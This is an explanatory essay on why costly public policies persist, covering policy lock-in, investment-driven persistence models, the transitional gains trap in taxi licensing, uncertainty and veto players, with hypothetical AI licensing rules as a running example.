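# Why costly policies persist, and whether AI safety rules could be reversed

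## What it means for a costly policy to be locked in

Governments often keep expensive policies long after the case for them has weakened. Economists and political scientists have several explanations, but they also disagree on the more basic question of whether a policy that has lasted can rightly be called a mistake.

American mass imprisonment is a good example of a locked-in policy. The United States has long had one of the highest imprisonment rates (sentenced prisoners per 100,000 residents) in the world. The system is very expensive, yet it outlasted repeated reform plans and two recessions in which states badly needed the money.

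AI regulation might provide a future example. Suppose a government fears that advanced AI could cause a disaster, so it requires a licence for training any large model and sets up an agency to test the models. Ten years later, researchers find that the danger never existed, or that a cheap technical fix deals with it. If the government would reliably repeal the licence requirement at that point, adopting it early, before anyone knows how large the danger is, risks only some years of needless expense. If it would not, a mistaken rule could hold back useful technology for decades, which gives people who are unsure about the danger a reason to hesitate.

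### Survival, persistence and lock-in

A policy regime is the set of laws, agencies, budgets and routines that together carry out a policy. The regime for imprisonment includes sentencing laws, prisons, guards, budgets and prosecutors' charging habits. An AI safety regime would consist of binding or agreed rules for preventing serious harm from advanced AI, and the bodies that apply them.

Survival means that a policy is still in force, whatever the reason. Persistence is narrower and means the effect of a past decision on whether the policy is in force later, compared with what would have happened without that decision.

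Suppose 100 towns banned private fireworks thirty years ago, another 100 very similar towns voted a ban down, and 90 of the adopting towns still have theirs. The persistence of the old vote is the difference between that 90 percent survival rate and the share of refusing towns that now have a ban. If 85 of the refusing towns have since adopted one, the vote made a difference of only five percentage points, and the bans are common because people in these places dislike fireworks. If only 20 have, persistence is 70 points, and it would be reasonable to ask which effects of the old vote explain the gap.

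Coate and Morris (1995) argue in *Policy Persistence* that the usual explanation of durable policies, that beneficiaries organize to defend them, is not enough to explain persistence. If farmers have the strength and the motive to keep a subsidy, they could presumably win it today from scratch. The subsidy would then exist whether or not an earlier government had introduced it, so the earlier decision doesn't explain why it exists now. An explanation of persistence has to show how adopting a policy changes people's incentives. Coate and Morris propose that investment does this, because a firm that has moved into a subsidized line of business will pay more to keep the subsidy than it would have paid to get it.

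A policy is locked in when it persists because of the effects of its adoption, even though a better alternative is known and available. The alternative must still be better after counting the switching cost, which is what firms, workers or agencies must spend to adapt when a policy is adopted or removed. Suppose a reporting system costs firms $10 million a year more than a simpler one would. At a discount rate of 5 percent, saving $10 million every year forever is worth $200 million today (10 divided by 0.05). If moving to the simpler system costs $300 million in software and retraining, keeping the old one is the right choice. If the move costs $50 million and still nobody makes it, the old system persists for some reason other than saving money.

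In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis call an outcome inefficient only if a better and feasible option was known, or is known now, and people fail to take it. They write about products, and their main example is the contest between two videotape formats, VHS and Beta. If the formats were equally good, the victory of VHS was arbitrary but harmless. If Beta turned out to be better in ways nobody could have known when people were buying their machines, the result was regrettable but, by their definition, not inefficient. By the same standard, an AI licensing rule passed in honest ignorance is not a failure when it is adopted. It becomes a failure, and is locked in, when people know that removing it would more than repay the cost of removal and it still stays, even if the law itself has not changed.

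Liebowitz and Margolis think such cases are rare in markets, because the losses give people a reason to seek something better. The political scientist Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, answers that this argument applies poorly to public institutions. An investor who spots a better product can profit by backing it, but nobody can patent a better sentencing law. Pierson also thinks that unforeseeable errors deserve more attention than Liebowitz and Margolis give them. Studying these errors may not help policymakers, but it is necessary for explaining how a country got its present institutions.

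### Showing that a policy is inefficient

An inefficient policy costs society more in total than it yields, or more than another way of reaching the same end. Critics who say they have shown that a policy is inefficient may mean either of these, or that the policy's last increment costs more than it yields.

A program's total benefits can exceed its total costs even when part of it is wasteful or a cheaper alternative exists. For example, an agency might carry out 200 safety inspections a year at $100,000 each, or $20 million in all. The 100 inspections at the riskiest sites prevent $50 million of damage, and the 100 at safer sites prevent $4 million. The program as a whole prevents $54 million of damage for $20 million, so abolishing it would be foolish. But the inspections at safer sites cost $10 million and prevent only $4 million of damage, so the agency should drop them. And if automatic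 sensors could prevent the full $54 million of damage for $5 million, the agency should replace all its inspectors with sensors.

People arguing about imprisonment often confuse these standards. Someone can want shorter sentences, because the last years of the longest ones cost more than they are worth, and still believe that the country needs prisons.

Some economists doubt any such finding about a policy that has lasted. *Was Your High-School Civics Teacher Right After All?* (Boudreaux 1996) describes a 1990 lecture in which George Stigler, a Nobel laureate in economics, made this case using American sugar subsidies. Stigler granted that the subsidies raise food prices and that consumers would be better off without them if removal were free. But he argued that sugar farmers are a powerful lobby, and that buying them off would cost consumers more than it is worth, since otherwise consumers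 would have done it already. On this view, a policy's survival is strong evidence that it is efficient. The economist Donald Wittman went further in a 1995 book, arguing that well-informed voters punish politicians who serve narrow interests, so democratic policies generally benefit the public.

If Stigler and Wittman were right, a policy that lasts would be efficient almost by definition. If an AI licensing requirement stayed in force for thirty years, we would have to conclude that it was worth having, however needless it seemed.

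Boudreaux concedes that the government probably subsidizes sugar farmers about as cheaply as anyone could. But consumers were paying two to three times the world price for sugar, and he thinks elections are a poor way to decide whether the subsidy is worth what it costs everybody else. An American voter casts at most nine votes for national office in six years, with tens of thousands of issues at stake, so no one can vote against the sugar program in particular.

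Boudreaux has the stronger argument. It is also hard to see what evidence could count against Stigler's reasoning, since a policy that lasts counts as efficient and one that is repealed had presumably stopped being efficient. Still, the point about removal holds. Critics of old policies do tend to compare them with a world in which the better policy is already in place, ignoring what the change would require.

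Whether a policy is inefficient is also hard to measure. People who agree on every fact about prisons may still disagree about how to weigh a prevented burglary against a year of a prisoner's life. AI safety rules are even harder to judge, because we would see no disaster whether a rule prevented one or was never needed. In practice, "shown to be inefficient" will often mean that most informed people have come to believe the policy is inefficient, while a minority with respectable arguments still disagrees.

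### What counts as a reversal

The clearest way for a legislature to reverse a policy is to repeal the law. Perhaps more often, it replaces the law with a weaker one. It can also keep the law's duties unchanged but postpone the date they begin, sometimes more than once, or leave an agency's powers intact but cut the funding for its staff. Officials can reverse a policy without the legislature by not enforcing it. The US Justice Department did roughly this from 2013, when it largely left state-licensed cannabis sellers alone although federal law still banned the drug.

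Counting only repeals therefore makes policies look more durable than they are. The forms also differ in how much relief they bring. Enforcement can resume after the next election, so a cautious firm may keep complying, and paying, for years after officials stop enforcing a rule. Loss of funds can even make a rule stricter. If the law requires a licence to train a large model, and budget cuts remove the people who issue licences, the result is closer to a ban than to a repeal.

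Whether any of these happens depends partly on a policy's constituency and its salience. The constituency is the people and organizations that gain from the policy and will defend it. Prison guards are part of the constituency for prisons, and companies that sell safety tests would be part of the constituency for a law that requires testing. Salience is how much attention voters and politicians pay to the policy. A rule that most voters would reject if asked can last a long time when few people pay attention to it.

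Veto points also normally protect existing policies. These are the people or bodies whose consent is needed to change a policy. An ordinary American statute has to get through the House, the Senate and usually the president. Pierson points to much higher barriers elsewhere, such as the unanimity that the European Union requires for some decisions and the several supermajorities needed to amend the US Constitution. Supporters of an old law normally need to hold only one veto point to save it. A sunset clause reverses this by ending the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so opponents need to hold only one veto point to let it expire.

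### The case for durable rules

Durability is often what people wanted from the law, so it is not a defect in itself. Pierson discusses a monarch who wants subjects to invest. They will hold back as long as the crown can seize what they build, and they have little reason to trust a promise that the monarch can withdraw. By handing control of taxation to a parliament, the monarch gives up that power but gets a richer country. Likewise, a company will put off building a power plant that takes thirty years to pay for itself, and an AI laboratory will put off hiring a large safety-testing team, if they expect the rules to change after the next election.

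Some protections are meant for times when a majority wants to remove them. The right to a fair trial, for example, matters most when the public is angry at the accused. An AI safety rule might need to be similarly hard to remove, since the pressure to drop it would probably be greatest when companies or countries are racing each other, which may also be when the danger is greatest.

Lawmakers also have a less attractive motive for making policies durable, which is to bind their rivals. Pierson cites the political scientist Terry Moe, who observed that politicians who expect to lose office may design agencies that nobody can easily control, including themselves. The public may gain nothing from this. Durability can also do harm before any bad law exists. Coate and Morris show that officials may reject a policy that would help everyone for a while because they correctly expect that it would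 never be repealed.

Short political horizons make a bad policy harder to leave. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to use political capital on the long-term finances of Social Security, calling them "some other guy's problem in [the year] 2010." In Pierson's account, politicians who could leave a bad policy face the same temptation, because the burdens of switching come now and the benefits come later, to somebody else. Short horizons also threaten good protections whose benefits are far off. Nobody knows for certain when an AI rule is adopted whether it is sound or mistaken, so making it easy to remove in case it is mistaken also weakens it if it is sound.

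### Path dependence, and what evidence can show

Path dependence, in the narrow sense that Pierson prefers, describes processes in which each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely, because the cost of leaving keeps rising. Pierson illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats. If the first draw is red, the chance of drawing red again rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after another red to 3/4. The thousandth ball added can shift the share of red by no more than a tenth of a percentage point, so the mix eventually settles at a level that depends on luck in the early draws. In politics, early choices are reinforced by things like set-up costs, skills that people have learned, the need to fit in with what others are doing, and guesses about which arrangement will win.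 Pierson argues that politics is more prone to path dependence than markets are, because badly run agencies don't lose customers to competitors and results are hard to measure. Still, a government can sometimes order everyone to switch at once, as Britain's did with the metric system, though the switching costs there were fairly low. Path dependence also doesn't imply that the outcome is bad, which would take separate evidence about the alternatives.

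Several kinds of evidence are available, and each has limits. Researchers can use a formal model to prove that a policy could create its own defenders even if everyone behaves sensibly, and to identify the conditions under which this could happen, but not to learn how often it does. Experimenters can isolate a motive by offering voters or officials a better option and recording whether they take it, though usually with much less at stake than in a real legislature.

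Close votes are the best evidence of persistence in the strict sense. Places where a measure barely passed are otherwise much like places where it barely failed, so researchers can attribute later differences in the law to the vote itself, at least for questions that end in near ties. Survival records cover far more laws. Researchers can use them to estimate a repeal hazard, the chance that a policy still in force is repealed in a given year, but a law may have a low hazard because it is popular rather than locked in. Case histories are needed to find out who lobbied and which committee blocked a bill, though historians tend to pick cases in which something striking happened. The record of AI rules bears most directly on an AI safety regime, but it is only a few years long. It provides evidence of how readily governments delay or weaken such rules while they are new, and very little so far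 about removing one that has been in force for decades.

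## Models in which a policy creates its own defenders

If a lobby is strong enough to keep a policy, the policy's earlier adoption matters only if it made the lobby stronger. Coate and Morris show how this can happen in a small model where a firm spends money to take advantage of a policy. The spending changes both how much the firm will pay to keep the policy and how much a policymaker will accept for keeping it.

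### One firm and two sectors

In each of two periods, the firm chooses to operate in sector A or sector B, which might be two regions or two lines of business, such as exports and goods that compete with imports. It pays a switching cost s each time it moves. The firm earns πA in A. In B it earns πB(1) if the government has a policy favoring that sector, such as a tariff, and πB(0) if it doesn't. While the firm is in B, the policy costs citizens C, which is more than it adds to the firm's profits there. The firm prefers B when the policy is in force and A when it isn't, even if it has to pay s to move.

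At the start of the second period, a policymaker decides whether to have the policy. The policymaker cares about both personal gain and society's total wealth (the firm's profits plus the citizens' gains or losses), and would give up γ units of society's wealth for one unit of personal gain. The firm can offer a contribution in return for the policy. The smallest contribution that will persuade the policymaker is society's loss from the policy divided by γ.

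Suppose πA = 10, πB(1) = 14, πB(0) = 6, s = 2, C = 12 and γ = 2. If the firm begins the second period in A, it would earn 12 with the policy (14, less 2 for moving) and 10 without it, so it will pay at most 2. Society's wealth would fall from 10 to 0, because the firm's profit of 12 would be offset by the citizens' loss of 12. The policymaker therefore wants 10/γ = 5, which is more than the firm will pay, so there is no policy.

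If the firm begins in B, it would earn 14 with the policy and 8 without it (10, less 2 for moving back), so it will now pay up to 6 to keep the policy. Society's wealth would be 2 with the policy and 8 without it, a loss of 6, so the policymaker will accept 3. The firm therefore pays the policymaker, and the policy stays in place.

| | Firm begins in A | Firm begins in B |
|---|---|---|
| Most the firm will pay | πB(1) − s − πA = 2 | πB(1) + s − πA = 6 |
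| Society's loss from the policy | Δ + s = 10 | Δ − s = 6 |
| Least the policymaker will accept | (Δ + s)/γ = 5 | (Δ − s)/γ = 3 |

Here the loss to society, before counting the cost of any moves, is Δ = C − [πB(1) − πA] = 8. The firm will pay 2s more when it begins in B, because it has already paid to enter and would have to pay again to leave. The policymaker is also cheaper to persuade, because ending the policy would now force the firm into another costly move. Society gains less by removing a policy once people have adapted to it.

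The firm's location depends in turn on the first-period policy. If the firm starts in A and the policy is in force, it earns 12 in the first period by moving to B and 11 in the second, after the contribution of 3. The total of 23 exceeds the 20 it would earn by staying in A, so it moves. Without the policy, moving would earn it 15, so it stays. The first-period decision on the policy therefore determines the second-period decision.

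In the model, the existing policy has no special protection. The policymaker has to adopt it again in the second period, as if every law had a sunset clause, and the firm pays for the renewal, so a sunset clause alone would not prevent this kind of persistence.

With s = 0, the firm's starting sector no longer matters. At γ = 2, the firm would pay 4 from either sector and the policymaker would want 4 in either case, a tie that Coate and Morris resolve against the policy. Wherever the firm began, a slightly greedier policymaker would adopt the policy and a slightly more public-spirited one would refuse it. The firm's location decides the outcome for values of γ between 1.4 and 3 when s = 1, and between 1 and 5 when s = 2. Outside these ranges, the policymaker is either too public-spirited ever to have the policy or greedy enough always to have it. The result also requires that voters don't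 respond to the first adoption by electing someone less easily swayed by payments.

### Refusing a policy because it would last

Coate and Morris call it a "political failure" when the political process doesn't lead to a feasible course of action that would leave everyone better off. In their model, this can happen because people foresee that a policy will persist.

In another example with the same profits, s = 1, C = 16 and γ = 2.5, and having the firm in B benefits citizens by 17 in the first period only. This could happen if a new industry needs protection while its workers learn the trade. One period of the policy would help everyone. Citizens would gain 17 − 16 = 1. The firm would earn 13 in B and 9 after moving back, for a total of 22, compared with 20 if it stayed in A throughout.

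But once in B, the firm wouldn't move back. It would pay up to 5 to keep the policy, and the next policymaker would accept 4.4. Over two periods citizens would lose 15, and society's total wealth would be 12 instead of 20. An incumbent who expects to lose the next election therefore wants 3.2 to adopt the policy. The firm offers no more than 2.6 because it knows it will have to pay again later, so the incumbent doesn't adopt the policy, even though it would be useful if it were temporary.

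A binding promise from the challenger to end the policy would solve the problem, but the challenger cannot make one. An incumbent certain of re-election would adopt the policy, but for a bad reason, since the incumbent would also receive the second contribution. In the version Coate and Morris published in 1999, it is voters who withhold support from policies with temporary benefits, because they expect the policies to remain after the benefits end.

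The same reasoning suggests that suspending a policy briefly could end it permanently. Using the first set of numbers, suppose the firm is in B and something suspends the policy for one period. If the firm stays in B and pays to bring the policy back, it earns 6 and then 11, or 17 in all. If it moves to A at once, it earns 8 and then 10, or 18. So it moves, and from A it will never pay enough to restore the policy. Coate and Morris apply this to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which lend to governments on condition that they change their policies. A condition that binds for only a few years could have permanent effects if it lasts long enough for firms to move.

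Investment can also protect a good reform. *Resistance to Reform*, a comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's model of how uncertainty blocks reform, gives the example of workers who change industries after a government opens up trade. Because they have already paid to switch, they vote to keep the reform. Some of them would have opposed it beforehand if they had known how it would affect them. This mechanism works through voting, so it doesn't depend on bribes or campaign money.

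### What happens if citizens organize

In Coate and Morris's model, only the firm lobbies. They acknowledge that their result depends on this assumption, which they justify with the economist Mancur Olson's argument that each citizen loses too little to bother organizing.

In the first example, the firm in B would pay up to 6, but the policymaker would need 3 of that to make up for society's loss, and so would gain at most 3. Citizens stand to lose 12 and could block the policy by offering slightly more than 3. If the units are millions of dollars and there are a million citizens, each would need to give about $3 to avoid losing $12. If citizens could collect that money, they would always win, and no policy that reduced total wealth would survive. In practice, few people would join a campaign over $12.

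Firms can have the same difficulty when many of them gain from a policy, because each would like the others to pay for the lobbying. In an appendix, Coate and Morris show that the firms may raise the money and the policy persists as before, or they may all hold back and lose a policy worth more to them than the lobbying would have cost. A policy with a few large beneficiaries is therefore probably safer from repeal than one with thousands of small ones, even if the total invested is the same.

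### The transitional gains trap

The firm in this model profits from the policy it defends. Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, earlier described an odder case in which a policy's defenders no longer get any special benefit from it.

Limits on taxi licences are the usual example. Suppose a city caps the number of taxis at 1,000 and gives the licences away. The cap raises fares, so each taxi earns $12,000 a year more than it would under open competition. If investors expect a return of 8 percent, a licence will sell for $150,000 (12,000 divided by 0.08). The first owners, who paid nothing, can sell their licences at that price and retire.

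The next owner pays the $150,000. The licence still brings in an extra $12,000 a year, but the $150,000 would have earned as much elsewhere, so the buyer makes no excess profit. If the city lifts the cap, the buyer loses the whole $150,000, while the people who received the windfall keep it. Passengers have paid high fares throughout. Tullock called the gains transitional because they go to whoever is in the industry when the program starts, and later entrants pay for them in advance.

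The defenders in Tullock's model have a stronger moral case than a greedy lobby would. A taxi driver who borrowed $150,000 to buy a licence at the going price has done nothing wrong, and repeal would ruin that driver. Other drivers may not own their licences. The D.C. Office of the Chief Financial Officer, in a briefing on proposals for Washington's taxis, noted that drivers who lease their licences earn very little after paying the owner.

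Actual prices don't exactly fit the simple version of Tullock's argument, in which later buyers earn only a normal return. According to the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, the price of a New York taxi licence (a "medallion") rose by more than 2,700 percent between 1975 and 2013, to well over $1 million, while the Dow Jones index of American shares returned 1,675 percent. People who bought in 1975 therefore did considerably better than normal. This is still compatible with Tullock's reasoning if buyers hadn't foreseen how scarce taxis would become. As the Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap* explains, when demand grows under a fixed cap, the gain goes to the people who hold medallions at the time, and later buyers pay a price that includes it. This can happen several times, and each time the new owners have more to lose.

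A policy can also create such defenders without a licence that anyone can sell, because crowding can use up a gain as fully as a high purchase price can. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, suggests that the first students at a subsidized state university gained a lot because degrees were scarce. More people then enrolled, until the last student to join did no better than by going straight to work. At that point, Tullock argues, the university costs the state money and gives its students no net benefit, but those halfway through a degree would still lose if it closed. This argument leaves out whatever the rest of society gains from educated people.

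The trap depends more on scarcity than on licensing. If an AI regulator gave a licence to every company that passed its safety tests, a licence would be worth no more than the cost of passing. If it allowed only five companies to train large models, each licence could be worth billions, and anyone who bought one of those companies would pay for the licence as part of the price.

### Paying the losers

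The standard remedy is to compensate the people who would lose from repeal. If a policy wastes money, ending it saves enough to pay them and still have some left. In Coate and Morris's first example, ending the policy would cost the firm 6 and save citizens 12, so any payment between 6 and 12 would leave both better off.

With taxis, the benefits of a buyout may exceed its cost by less. Suppose the cap costs passengers $15 million a year, of which $12 million goes to licence holders and $3 million is the value of rides that people give up because of the fares. At a discount rate of 8 percent, ending the cap is worth $187.5 million to passengers, and buying out all 1,000 licences costs $150 million. But taxes discourage some work and investment, and if that does 30 cents of damage for each dollar raised, the buyout costs $195 million in total and isn't worth doing. This is a respectable version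 of Stigler's defense of the sugar program, but it depends on the numbers. If the lost rides were worth $5 million a year instead of $3 million, the buyout would be worth doing.

The payment also has to replace the policy, not add to it. Coate and Morris consider a policymaker who can give the firm cash as well as the policy. If nothing limits how much the policymaker will take from citizens, the firm gets the cash and keeps the policy. If there is a limit, the firm may prefer to take everything in cash, in which case the policy ends.

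Expecting compensation also changes what firms do before repeal. With s = 2, a firm that knew the policy would last one period would gain nothing by moving into B, since the extra profit of 4 would just cover the cost of moving in and back out. If it also expected a payment of 6 on repeal, it would move. A government that always compensates therefore encourages people to invest in policies that everyone expects to be repealed.

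Whether medallion owners deserve compensation became a practical question when ride-hailing services such as Uber let drivers without medallions compete for passengers. In *Regulatory Takings and Ridesharing*, Suska (2016) argues that the owners have a weak legal claim under the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Suska treats whether they ought to be paid as a separate question.

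Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, argues that governments can abandon most bad economic policies but that the harm from restrictive licensing is usually irreversible. Tullock was similarly pessimistic, and ended his 1975 paper with the advice that "we should try to avoid getting into this kind of trap in the future." AdamSmithWorks' *Avoid Traps with Adam Smith and Gordon Tullock* compares Tullock's view with Adam Smith's discussion of repealing tariffs and concludes that Smith was more hopeful about escaping such traps.

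Politicians may not want to escape Tullock's trap. *Transitional gains and rent extraction* (Holcombe 2019) connects the trap with a practice in which politicians demand payment from people by threatening to take away a privilege. Owners who have spent $150,000 each on licences are good targets for such threats, and a politician who bought them out would lose a source of contributions.

### Bureaucracies that create their own supporters

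Like firms, officials can defend a policy. *Emergence and Persistence of Inefficient States* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2011) describes a country with a rich elite and a poor majority, where the government needs bureaucrats to collect taxes. An ordinary wage is enough to make them work if the government can easily catch those who shirk. Otherwise it has to pay more, so that they have something to lose if caught.

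As a simplified example, suppose a bureaucrat would need $10,000 to make the effort of doing the job properly, and loses the whole wage if caught shirking. If supervisors catch every shirker, a wage of $10,000 is enough. If they catch only half, the wage has to be $20,000, because a shirker then expects to keep $10,000, which equals an honest worker's wage minus the $10,000 of effort. Bad supervision therefore gives every bureaucrat $10,000 more than the effort requires.

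In the model, the rich hold power at first but expect democracy to bring higher taxes. Before it arrives, they choose a badly supervised bureaucracy. Once elections begin, the party of the poor wants to improve supervision, which would let it raise more tax at lower cost. The bureaucrats know this and vote with the rich, who keep both taxes and supervision low. The rich may also hire more bureaucrats than the country needs, to gain their votes.

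The bureaucrats would not believe a promise from the poor to keep their high wages, because the poor would gain by breaking it once in office. The rich are believable because they would lose power if they reformed the bureaucracy. The alliance between the rich and the bureaucrats therefore depends on the bureaucracy's inefficiency, and a well-run agency would have given its staff much less reason to join.

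The model applies only under fairly narrow conditions. A country permanently under the rich, or permanently democratic with a poor majority, would choose an efficient bureaucracy, because an inefficient one would not benefit those in power. The arrangement is more likely where inequality is high and people care about the future. The extra pay must also be large enough to win the bureaucrats' votes, but not so large that the rich would rather accept higher taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that the rich and the bureaucrats together would rarely make up a majority, so in practice the elite would also need other methods, such as lobbying or buying votes.

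Their main illustration is Brazil, where the political elite used a greatly expanded state to build an electoral coalition during the move to democracy between 1943 and 1945. Public employees later became some of the strongest supporters of the old order, and governments resisted pressure from the International Monetary Fund to reform the public sector. This history fits the model well, but they chose it as an example, so it is weak evidence that the mechanism is common.

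### Persistence where nobody has invested

These models all apply only if people have invested because of the policy or draw an income from it. Coate and Morris state that their model implies policies should persist more where people have sunk more money into them. A tariff that has drawn whole industries into a country should be hard to remove. A rule should be much easier to remove if nobody has bought a licence, built a factory or taken a job because of it, and adopting such a rule should make little difference to whether it is in force decades later.

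If rules of that second kind persisted just as strongly, investment could not be the main cause of persistence, and other explanations would look more likely. People may fight harder to keep something than they would have fought to get it, even if they had invested nothing in it. Changing policy may also be expensive in itself, which would make policies last even without a lobby to defend them. Zhao and Kling (2000), in *Policy Persistence in Environmental Regulation*, show that a sensible regulator who expects future changes to be costly will often make smaller changes now, or none.

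A fair test of these models has to measure how much people invested in response to each policy before looking at which policies lasted. Almost any law leads somebody to learn a procedure or form a habit, and a researcher who counted all of that as investment could explain every surviving law after the fact. Close referendums provide little evidence that policies build their own support over time, which is some reason to doubt that policies usually last because they create their own defenders.

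## Models in which uncertainty and voting rules block reform

A costly policy can last even if nobody has invested because of it and no lobby defends it. One possible reason is that people don't know who would gain from ending it.

### Not knowing who will gain

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik 1991) gives an example in which a majority votes down a reform that would make a majority better off. The paper is about trade reform, but its argument applies equally to repealing an old law.

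In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 60 work in an industry that a reform would hurt and 40 work in one that it would help. If the reform passed, 20 of the 60 would move to the better industry and gain overall. In all, 60 people would gain 0.2 each and 40 would lose 0.2 each, a net gain of 0.04 per person. If people knew in advance who the 20 were, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40.

But nobody knows which of the 60 would gain. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2, an expected loss of about 0.067. All 60 therefore vote no, and the reform fails, even though they are rational and risk-neutral and know exactly how many people would gain.

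The gainers could promise to compensate the losers, since they would gain 12 in total and the losers would lose only 8. But once the reform is in place and people know who gained, the gainers can use their majority to vote to end the payments, so the losers have little reason to trust the promise.

Uncertainty can also get an unpopular reform through. In another of their examples, 90 of 100 voters work in the industry that the reform will hurt. Twenty of them will end up gaining, as will the 10 voters outside the industry. These 30 people gain 0.3 each, and the other 70 lose 0.067 each. If everyone knew who would gain, the reform would fail by 70 votes to 30. But the 90 don't know, and each has an expected gain of 0.015, so everyone votes yes.

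After that vote, 70 people find out that the reform has made them worse off, and they can repeal it at the next opportunity. When a reform fails, nobody finds out who would have gained from it, so the same people vote no every time. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that this asymmetry favors existing policies, since an unpopular reform that passes will later be repealed, but voters can keep rejecting a reform that would have been popular once in place.

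Voters who foresee a repeal may also reject a reform they would accept if it were permanent. Suppose each of the 90 must first spend 0.02 on retraining. Over two years, a permanent reform is worth about 0.03 to each of them, which covers the cost. If they expect a repeal after one year, the reform is worth only 0.015, so they vote no.

As evidence, Fernandez and Rodrik point to Taiwan and South Korea in the 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments there opened trade against the wishes of business, and business later became the new policy's strongest defender. This fits the model, but investment could also explain it, since firms that had built export factories would want to keep using them.

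If the model is right, an old policy should be harder to repeal than a new one. Firms that have been under a rule for two years remember how they did without it, but after twenty years few can say how they would do if it were repealed. This uncertainty might develop much sooner with an AI licensing rule, because the industry changes so fast that a firm's memory of working without a licence would soon be a poor guide to how it would do without one now.

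### When uncertainty helps reform

Ciccone's (2004) comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's model, also called *Resistance to Reform*, shows that uncertainty doesn't always favor the existing policy. Suppose 60 people would gain 1 each from a change and 40 would lose 2 each, for a total loss of 20. This harmful change passes by 60 to 40 if people know whether they will gain or lose, but fails if nobody knows, because everyone then expects to lose 0.2. When all voters are equally uncertain, each one's expected gain is the total gain divided by the number of voters, so uncertainty blocks only changes that make society poorer. It blocks a good reform in Fernandez and Rodrik's example because 40 people know they will gain, which leaves the others with worse odds.

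In Ciccone's comment, workers who change industries after a reform then defend it, which can also preserve a reform that passed only because of uncertainty. Suppose a worker earns 10 a year before a reform. Afterwards the same job pays 9 and a job in the favored industry pays 12, but moving there costs this worker 5. Over two years, the worker would get 20 without the reform, 18 by staying in the old job and 19 by moving. A worker who knew this would vote against the reform. But if it passes while the worker is still unsure of the moving cost, and it looks likely to last, the worker will move. At the next election, the worker would earn 12 with the reform and 10 without it, and so votes to keep it.

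Fernandez and Rodrik's own trade model allows for this, so it doesn't establish a general bias against reform, though what their example describes could still happen. Whether uncertainty protects a particular law depends on how many people can already tell they would gain from repeal, and on what the rest expect.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

Sometimes everyone agrees that a policy has to end, but it continues for years because they disagree about who should pay for the change. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, model this as a war of attrition. The idea comes from biology, where two animals fight over a prize, the fight harms both, and the one that holds out longer wins.

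In their model, a government covers part of a large deficit by printing money. The inflation hurts everybody, and higher taxes would end it. Either of two groups can block a tax plan, and whichever gives in first will pay more than half of the new taxes. Each group knows how badly inflation hurts its own members, but not how badly inflation hurts the other group.

Suppose the new taxes come to $100 billion, of which the group that gives in pays $70 billion and the other pays $30 billion. Outlasting the other side is then worth $40 billion. If another month of inflation costs a group $2 billion, the group will keep waiting as long as it sees more than a 5 percent chance that the other will give in during that month (2 divided by 40). More generally, a group waits as long as

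p × G > c

where p is the chance that the other side gives in during the next month, G is the gain from winning and c is the cost of waiting for a month.

The groups that suffer most give in early. As months pass without a settlement, each side learns that its opponent must be fairly tough and lowers its estimate of p, until one side decides that waiting is no longer worthwhile. Reform can therefore happen even though nothing visible has changed.

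Delay requires both the unequal burden and the uncertainty. If the groups had to split the taxes equally, neither would gain by waiting. And if they knew which of them could hold out longer, the weaker one would give in immediately to avoid the losses from waiting.

France in the 1920s is one of Alesina and Drazen's main cases. In the autumn of 1922 the finance minister proposed a 20 percent increase in income tax. Conservatives wanted higher taxes on goods instead, and Socialists wanted a levy on wealth. For eighteen months parliament did nothing, while inflation rose sharply and investors moved their money abroad. Raymond Poincaré, the prime minister, balanced the budget in 1926 with a program much like one he had tried in 1924. Israel's government similarly ended high inflation in 1985 with many measures it had earlier rejected.

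### What this implies for downturns

A downturn usually makes waiting more expensive. If c doubles to $4 billion a month, a group needs a 10 percent chance of winning that month to justify holding out, so one group gives in sooner. A crisis can leave a country better off if the delay it prevents would have cost more than the crisis.

This prediction assumes that G stays the same. If the downturn also doubles the bill that the groups have to share, winning is worth $80 billion, the threshold is still 5 percent, and no group has a new reason to settle. Anything that makes waiting easier also delays reform. Indexation makes inflation easier to live with by raising wages automatically with prices, and foreign aid can make a deficit easier to sustain. Federal aid in a recession may likewise leave a state under little pressure to close an expensive program.

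France had large deficits again in the 1930s, this time with falling prices, and didn't resolve them before the Second World War. Alesina and Drazen suggest that, without inflation, the cost of waiting may have seemed too low for anyone to give in. That may be true, but without a separate measure of that cost, one could explain any delay this way.

Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, tested the prediction with data on many countries between 1960 and 2003. They defined a fiscal crisis as a deficit above 4.75 percent of GDP, which covered the worst 25 percent of their observations. In the year after a crisis, deficits fell by 1.5 percentage points of GDP in parliamentary systems and by 1.9 points more than that in presidential ones. They attribute the difference to presidents being harder to block, which makes resistance harder for the losing side.

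An unusually large deficit tends to shrink anyway as the economy recovers, so part of the fall may not be due to reform. The larger fall under presidents is harder to explain this way. Alesina and colleagues also acknowledge that cause and effect are difficult to separate, and that an earlier study by Drazen and Easterly found support for the crisis hypothesis for inflation but not for budget deficits. Even clear evidence that governments reduce large deficits after a fiscal crisis wouldn't imply that they end a particular expensive program in a recession, because they can cut something else.

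### Who can block a change

A policy can also survive when everybody knows exactly what repeal would do and who would lose from it. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) compares political systems by whose agreement they require to change the existing policy.

Suppose we can rate the strictness of a licensing law from 0 (no law) to 100. The House wants a strictness of 30, the Senate 50 and the president 70, and each prefers laws closer to its own position. All three must agree to any change. If the current law is at 60, the president will block any move down and the House will block any move up. The same is true of every law between 30 and 70, so political scientists call this range the gridlock zone.

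A law at 90 is easier to change, because all three want something weaker. The president will accept anything between 50 and 90, since both are equally far from 70. The House and the Senate will accept anything in that range too, so if the House makes the proposal, the law could fall to 50. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture from 2020 concludes from such examples that moderate policies are hard to move, but that when policy does move, it often moves a long way.

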